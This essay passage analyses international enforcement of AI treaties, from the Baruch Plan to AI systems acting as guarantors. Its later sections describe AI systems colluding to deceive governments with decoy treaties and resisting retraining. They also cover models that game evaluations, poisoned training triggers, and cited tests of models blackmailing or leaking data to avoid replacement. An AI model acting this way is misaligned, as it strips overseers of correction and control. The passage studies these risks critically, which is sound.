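The plan grew out of a report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, did the most to shape it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The group that wrote it doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. It wanted an international authority to own all the dangerous plants, so that inspectors would know that any they found in other hands were illegal. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

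This authority would have been too weak to rule anyone. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement depended on openness and cooperation. Other governments would have had to decide how to respond to a seizure.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations (UN) Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he kept international ownership and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that built a bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its work. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters so that punishment could come quickly. He estimated that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in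 secret.

Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishment. The great powers could have punished a small state together, but punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a world war, whatever the voting rules were. Acheson later wrote that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to put the Soviets off.

The two sides disagreed over the order of disarmament as much as over the veto. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge only after the controls were working. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks first. Both proposals raised a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes. Baruch's order required the Soviets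 to open their territory and then rely on an American promise to disarm, while Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their advantage and then rely on a Soviet promise to admit inspectors.

The Americans feared that an enforcer would be too weak to stop cheating, while the Soviets feared that it would be strong enough to rule them on America's behalf. The Soviet fear had some basis. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account slanted towards the Soviet side, claims that the majority in the proposed authority "clearly belonged to the United States". The commission's vote on 30 December 1946 supports the claim. Ten members voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only make recommendations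 to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

A better voting rule might not have saved the plan. The Soviet bomb project was already under way, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. So the plan's failure is good evidence that rivals find it hard to agree on a guarantor, but weaker evidence that they could never design an acceptable one.

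In 1957, eight years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them and has no force of its own. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The IAEA's record partly supports this. Most countries that promised to forgo nuclear weapons have kept that promise, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb.

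### The Security Council's exemption for the strong

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action against a state that threatens the peace. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a resolution against the use of force in Egypt, days before they landed troops there. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

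The veto avoids the guarantor dilemma by exempting the strongest members from enforcement. Suppose that in the earlier example of five powers, only A and B, the two strongest, have vetoes. Neither can face enforcement, and when they agree, they can defeat the other three together. The smaller powers are safe from A and B only while the two disagree, and during a disagreement the council gives them no protection from anyone else.

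The UN's founders intended the Security Council to have forces it could call on. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members were to sign agreements promising it troops, aircraft and bases. The military chiefs of the five permanent members tried to work out the details. The United States suggested a force of 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, and the Soviet Union 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. The Soviets also wanted all five to supply identical contingents, so that no country would dominate the force. The others wanted each country to supply what it had most of, which would have left much of the air and sea power in American hands. The chiefs gave up in 1948, and no country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

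The UN Security Council has no troops of its own, so it has relied on its members' forces. In 1950 it recommended that members help South Korea and asked the United States to command their forces. It could do this only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and so cast no veto. In 1990 it authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Without troops, the council can't seize power by force, but it can enforce its decisions only when a strong member is willing to fight. Under an AI agreement, it could act against a third country's project but not against an American or Chinese one.

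### Designs for AI

Few governments want a strong AI authority at present. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. That can change quickly, though. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's finding that the atomic bomb's impact and the sense of crisis after 1945 led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme.

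*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the oldest of the AI designs considered here, proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. The paper leaves aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible and what rules would be needed to enforce it, so the proposal is more a goal than a constitution.

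A more detailed design came from MIRI in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which would cost about $500,000) would have to move to a monitored site.

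A plan published online in 2026 would instead let development continue under a single international body. That body would hold most of the world's frontier computing power at a few secure sites, and member states would keep their own means of shutting it down. The table compares this pooled-compute plan with the MIRI draft and the two older designs.

| | Baruch Plan | Security Council | MIRI draft | Pooled-compute plan |
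|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An authority, by majority | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | The United States and China, by consensus | An executive that member states appoint |
| Who holds the force | Not specified | States that volunteer | Each party | The body controls access to AI; states hold off-switches and missiles |
| Who can block | No state, on punishment | Any permanent member | Either of the two | A large minority can halt AI work |
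| What stops usurpation | Plants spread among countries | The veto and the lack of an army | Mutual vetoes and separate forces | Limits on the body's use of AI, and the states' means of shutting it down |
| If the strongest member leaves | Others have perhaps a year's warning | The council loses that member's forces | It must give up its chips or risk attack | Others can switch off or attack its chips |

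### Decisions and vetoes

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which can add others. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. The body's director-general can tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The draft gives the United States and China vetoes that can prevent dangerous work in some cases and obstruct enforcement in others. A training run that needs approval can start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both agreed in writing, so either country can stop it. Inspecting a suspected secret site also requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A veto is therefore safest where disagreement keeps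 the dangerous activity from starting.

The two council members can amend the treaty for everyone, while other parties may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues justify the small council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent. That is an advantage when AI changes quickly, but countries such as France or India would be governed by two members they could not outvote. A larger council would protect the smaller countries better, but it would also mean more vetoes over inspections.

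The pooled-compute plan has a stronger executive, modelled on the High Authority that ran the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries from 1952. A parliament could dismiss the executive. Member states would hold remote off-switches for the chips, and a minority of perhaps 30 per cent, acting together, could use them to stop the body's work but not to direct it.

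Suppose there are ten members and any three can together use the off-switches. A coalition would need eight members to protect a dangerous project, leaving only two to object. But any three could also threaten to cut off everyone's AI services unless the others paid them. If using the switches took six members, such threats would be harder to make, but a coalition of five could protect the project. The plan's author would consider a threshold above half. The better threshold depends on whether members have more to fear from extortion or from collusion, which nobody can know in advance.

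### Force in the hands of the members

Neither design gives the authority an army. Under the MIRI draft, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking and seizing chips to air strikes. The acting party should try sanctions first unless there is no time. It must publish its reasons, may not annex territory and must stop when the threat ends. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

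This resembles deterrence by sabotage between rivals, except that a treaty defines when sabotage is legitimate. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it. They argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. That is plausible when the target is a third country that both leading powers oppose. But China is unlikely to treat an American strike on a Chinese data centre as lawful enforcement of a treaty, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese strike on those terms either.

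The body in the pooled-compute plan would punish members mainly by withholding AI, much as the European Union withholds money. It would first restrict a member's access to the best models and then, for grave offences, cut its general computing power. This could work well against countries that rely on the body's services, but it would do little to a state that had seized chips and models on its own territory. Against such a state, the body would use the off-switches and, as a last resort, missiles. The plan would put the data centres in remote places so that a strike would kill few people.

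### The danger from the authority itself

A body that alone held the most advanced AI would have the advantage that each rival fears the other will gain. *Taking control* (2023), a companion to the consortium proposal, describes closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances, together with democratic oversight. The security measures would help keep out thieves, but would make it harder for parliaments and journalists to know what happened inside. Baruch wanted his authority to lead the world in nuclear knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. An AI body would need similar expertise, which could include systems able to plan, persuade and hack for whoever controlled them.

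The pooled-compute plan limits the body to a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, and the states have off-switches to back up that limit. But if the body turned on its members, it could use the world's best AI to search for flaws in the switches, so the members would need a way to stop it that did not depend on software. Cutting the power lines or bombing the sites would work only while the models remained at those sites.

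Scher and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a treaty that would prevent anyone from having superintelligence. They argue that without it, perhaps one to ten people would control the first such system. They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, which include holding chips centrally and monitoring researchers, and they suggest narrow powers, openness and international controls as safeguards. The treaty is probably less dangerous than one company owning a superintelligence. But a researcher in an authoritarian state might still be worse off than she is now if she had to account for her work to the police, and foreign inspectors could do little to help her.

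### When the strongest member leaves

A member could leave the MIRI treaty on twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

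If the United States left, it would be far harder to punish than North Korea. A state that left in order to race would want to keep its chips, and the remaining members would have to choose between accepting this and attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues therefore mention that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters. A switch would work without the leaver's cooperation and would be much less dangerous than a missile strike. But either side could also shut down the other's clusters first and then race while they were off. A switch that shut down both countries' clusters at once would prevent this, unless one of them had a hidden stock of chips.

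Even under international ownership, every data centre would stand on some country's territory, where the government could seize it. Baruch expected a state that seized a nuclear plant to need months to make a bomb. A government that seized a working data centre with its models could start using them the same day, so an authority over AI would have much less time to respond.

### The enforcement breaking point

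All these designs assume that somebody can find the computers that matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines when that assumption fails. It divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the monitors, and finding chips that are already hidden. A policy's "enforcement breaking point" is the level of computing power at which it stops being effective at its task. As a dangerous project comes to need less computing power, more policies pass their breaking point.

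Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a secret data centre gets harder to tell from an ordinary building as it shrinks. They expect the other two tasks to remain manageable for longer, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few companies make the essential parts of new ones. The table combines their descriptions with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations if its chips ran at their full rated speed.

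| Computing power, in H100 chips | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

Real training runs may manage only half that speed, which would double the times. Even so, about $3 million worth of chips in a container could break the draft's central limit within a year. Satellites can usually spot a facility of 10,000 chips that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

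The best defence against secret data centres is to track AI chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to trying to detect the data centres themselves, though most of the verification methods they describe still need years of research. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. That number could grow with each year that passes before an agreement.

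Better algorithms have also been reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability, by a factor of three each year according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Their proposed treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Enforcing the research limits would mean interviewing scientists, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible, but it would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

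An authority that can no longer detect small computing clusters could also threaten harsher punishments, but larger penalties give it more to gain by turning on its members. Either way, as dangerous AI needs less computing power, members have to give the authority more power over them to get the same protection.

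## An AI system as guarantor

With only two members, a guarantor strong enough to restrain either one is safe only if both would resist it, and the United States and China are unlikely to trust each other to do so. One alternative to limiting the enforcer's strength is to find an enforcer that would never misuse it. The third premise of the guarantor dilemma is that whoever can defeat any party can dictate to all of them. An AI system in command of weapons could do this too, but its designers might be able to ensure that it never did. Human officials can't give that assurance, because they have their own ambitions and are eventually replaced by people the parties have not met.

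### The argument of *Freeing Thucydides*

A short 2026 post, *Freeing Thucydides*, makes this case and labels it speculative. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a dominant one. The post credits Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, with the idea that AI could end such traps. The argument has five steps:

1. Armies are expensive, so rivals would gain by agreeing to give them up. Each refuses to disarm because the others could then break their promises.
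2. The rivals lack an enforcer that can detect and punish a breach, and that can safely receive each side's secrets and check them. The American states built an enforcer over themselves, but rival powers have never had one they could all trust with the necessary force.
3. An AI system in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely. No human institution can offer that.
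4. The rivals' own AI systems could work out the deal. They could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or hold weights in joint custody.
5. Leaders would accept the deal because they would already rely on AI systems to run their armies and economies, and those systems would explain why it was better than the alternative.

The rivals would not need compatible goals. If both want the same thing, they could draw lots, like the two claimants to a throne in Powell's example, and an AI enforcer could make the loser accept the result. The post makes an exception for rivals who value harm to each other for its own sake, since the destruction of war is then no longer bad for both.

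The argument is weakest on timing. The post says that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but predicts that the higher stakes will push rivals towards a deal. One commenter replied that the uncertainty might instead become intolerable and lead to war. In the earlier example of a rising and a declining state, higher stakes encouraged a settlement only when they made war more destructive. The post also acknowledges that one power might gain a decisive advantage before anyone builds the enforcer.

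It acknowledges that the deal would give all military power to a singleton that does not die and has no outside rivals, so its control could last forever. The balance of power on the day of the negotiation would determine what each party got. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide everything among themselves and make the division permanent.

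### How long an AI institution could keep its aims

The third step needs an AI system that keeps its rules for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had already argued that this is feasible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI systems and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its original aims for millions of years.

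States have usually lost their aims through invasion, rebellion, new ideas or the death of their leaders. An AI institution could store copies of itself around the world, so that no local disaster would destroy it, and use error-correcting codes to keep the copies exact. Its working systems would still have to learn about the world, and learning might change their aims. In a hard case, the institution could therefore start several fresh copies of the original system, explain the facts to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. Copies that had changed less would supervise systems that had learned a great deal on the job.

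Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares using an AI system as guarantor to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their reading of the US Constitution as final. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Some of the methods are alarming. An institution that wanted to prevent any change in its aims could halt research in philosophy and technology to avoid raising questions its founders had not considered. It could also assign an AI system to watch every person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't think this much surveillance would be necessary, and they don't recommend it. They claim only that it is possible, and they leave open whether anyone would do it.

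They are least certain about giving AI systems the intended aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They think this would be easier for a dominant institution because it could ban competing systems and spend as long as it liked on testing. Rival powers could do neither, because they would need the enforcer before anyone was dominant, and probably in a hurry.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

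*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a more modest proposal that leaves the weapons with the states. It adapts the idea of AI systems that refuse their own government's unlawful orders. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before starting a large training run, for example, an agent would look for clauses that the run might break and work out what they meant. It could consult the rulings of an arbitration body if the treaty had one. The agent would refuse if the risk of a breach was higher than the treaty allowed.

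A particular concern in the paper is "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. A henchman might break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. The other side could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume it had, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. In support, the paper cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated a task to an AI agent, and the agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

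Under this arrangement, a treaty-following agent can only decline to take part in a breach by its own side. It has no authority over another state, cannot punish a breach and does not defend the victim. The scheme avoids the guarantor dilemma by trying to make the bargain hold without a guarantor. If a state evades its own agents, the other parties have to detect the breach and respond themselves.

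A state could try to evade them in several ways:

- It could use agents that the treaty does not cover, such as those of another department or a private company. Covering every agent on a state's territory would close this gap but would be much harder to check.
- It could have people do the forbidden work.
- It could show inspectors one version of an agent and use another. The paper suggests publishing each agent's standing instructions, but acknowledges that the parties would still have to verify that the agents in use had them.
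- It could retrain the agent after signing, or feed it false information about what it was doing.
- It could press for a convenient reading of the treaty. Language models tend to agree with their users, and their stated reasoning is not always the reasoning that produced the answer.

It is unclear whether the last route would work, even though models have become good at legal argument. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, judges gave AI-written entries average to superior scores without knowing that AI had written them. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned models about customary international law, the models described the correct method but did not use it.

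Partial evasion matters more for some treaties than for others. According to the estimate in the AI scenario discussed next, under a treaty that limits AI research, a state that hides 5 per cent of its computing power can do the forbidden research only about 5 per cent as fast. But if a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, a few uncovered agents might be enough to carry one out.

### Two endings for one enforcer

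*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a treaty-enforcing AI in detail. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The story then splits into two versions, depending on how an oversight committee votes. Both lead to a treaty enforced by an AI called Consensus-1.

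In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its own interests. The Chinese system also has aims its makers did not intend. In 2029, after a frightening arms build-up, the two governments agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which is supposedly designed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips. But the two AI systems design Consensus-1 together as a compromise between their own aims, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

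In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent systems, leading to Safer-4, which serves its American overseers. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, still has aims of its own and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal at China's expense. The two AIs write a decoy treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce the real one, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. New chips in both countries will run only this AI. Once most chips have been replaced, neither government can attack the other without winning a civil war against its own machines.

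Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. In 2030 China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government called the United Nations but plainly under American control. The scenario leaves open whether the small committee that controls the American AI gives up its power.

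Consensus-1 does not, in either ending, betray the systems that designed it. People lose control because they never learn, or learn too late, what those systems had agreed. This is a serious problem for the fourth and fifth steps of *Freeing Thucydides*, in which the rivals' AI systems negotiate the deal and then persuade their leaders to accept it. A leader who can't check the advice can't tell a good settlement from a decoy.

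*AI 2027* is a story, not evidence of how likely any of this is. Its team hoped the scenario would not happen, and found the second ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. Thomas Larsen, one of the five team members, later co-wrote a report recommending a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

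### Checking the enforcer's aims

The simplest test of an AI guarantor is to put it in many simulated crises and see what it does. If it passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar situations. But this result applies to real crises only if they resemble the tests and the system behaves the same way in both. A system that could recognise a test could pass all 3,000 and still seize power at the first real opportunity. Researchers have already observed models behaving differently when they detect an evaluation.

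Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the testers should be AI systems at least as capable as the one they are testing, so that they would notice any flaw that gave the test away. Some situations are still impossible to simulate. For example, a system might misbehave only when shown the factors of an enormous number, which the testers can't calculate. Such a system would need supervision whenever something unprecedented happened, unless the testers had tools to read its reasoning directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a patient institution could more likely than not build such tools eventually, but nobody has them yet.

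Rivals also have to agree on who runs the tests. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is deceiving its makers if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed, using older models, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans answer that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it runs the security of the data centres. The dispute has no obvious solution, because each side distrusts any tool that the other could have influenced.

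Current models do not reliably stay within the limits that people set for them. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models, acting as a company's agents, resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when the company's goals changed, often despite direct orders not to. Researchers contrived these situations, so the tests are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. But in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems. Nobody had trained these models to be guarantors, and better training may help, but there is currently no good basis for the strong guarantees that *Freeing Thucydides* expects.

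The tests involving replacement are especially relevant to a guarantor. If one party could retrain the enforcer, the other would not trust it, so the designers of Consensus-1 make it resist retraining. But an enforcer that resists retraining will also resist having its mistakes corrected. The parties could allow changes that they both approve, but a party that benefited from a flaw could refuse to fix it. If either party could switch the enforcer off alone, a party about to face punishment would do so.

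### Sabotage during training

A party could also corrupt the enforcer while helping to build it, perhaps by adding training examples that teach the system to favour its side when a secret signal appears. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that a jointly trained system could contain subtle sabotage and that every means of checking it would also need checking. It argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

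The earlier example shows roughly how much is enough. War is worth 4 to each side. Under the bargain, the rising side gives up all of today's yield, worth 1, and the guarantor secures the declining side a fixed share of every later yield. Suppose each side fears that its rival has corrupted the guarantor, which would leave the victim with nothing after today.

If the declining side's share is 0.45, the bargain is worth 5.05 to it (1 + 0.9 × 4.5) with an honest guarantor and 1 with a corrupted one. It should accept if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below about 26 per cent. The rising side would get 4.95 with an honest guarantor and nothing with a corrupted one, so it should accept if it thinks the chance is below about 19 per cent.

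| Declining side's share of later yields | Highest chance of sabotage the declining side would accept | Highest chance of sabotage the rising side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 26% |
| 0.45 | 26% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 11% |

So the reply is somewhat persuasive. Two states that expect a war could reasonably accept an enforcer even if each thought there was a one-in-six chance that it secretly worked for the other.

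The reply is much weaker if the enforcer might turn on both sides, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Suppose each side counts that outcome as a loss of 40, four times the value of the whole prize. With a share of 0.45 and no other risk, the rising side would prefer war if it thought the chance of a takeover was above about 2 per cent. The figure of 40 is arbitrary, but a leader who took extinction seriously would probably choose a larger one. Joint training would not remove this danger, because both sides might use the same flawed methods.

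### A faithful enforcer of a bad bargain

Even an enforcer that did exactly what the parties had agreed could do great harm. The US Constitution required the states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Before the Civil War, northern legislatures barred state officials from helping slave-catchers, and northern juries often acquitted people who had rescued fugitives. An AI system that enforced the clause as the framers understood it would have sent the fugitives back.

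Countries absent from the negotiations would be worst off. An American–Chinese deal might divide the world's computing power or minerals, and the enforcer would hold India and Brazil to terms they had never accepted. Citizens of the two powers could be little better off if the enforcer protected their governments from rebellion.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is better than fixed rules, but the first negotiators would still decide who could vote and on what. A government that does not let its own people vote it out is unlikely to accept an enforcer that would let them.

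The parties could also put an end date on the arrangement. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, because everyone would rather remove military power from the contest forever than leave the balance open to challenge. But in the example, the declining side does not need a permanent guarantee. If the guarantor secured the declining side a share of 0.45 for eleven periods and then stood down, waiting would be worth about 4.06 to that side, more than the 4 it would get from war. The rising side would set the terms after that, but the declining side would gain nothing by fighting because the shift in power would be long over.

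If a period lasts two and a half years, about as long as the missile-defence talks took, eleven periods come to about 27 years. A new shift in power at the end could bring back the danger of war, so the parties might have to negotiate again. They would also need to be sure the system would stand down on the agreed date, after commanding both sides' weapons for 27 years.
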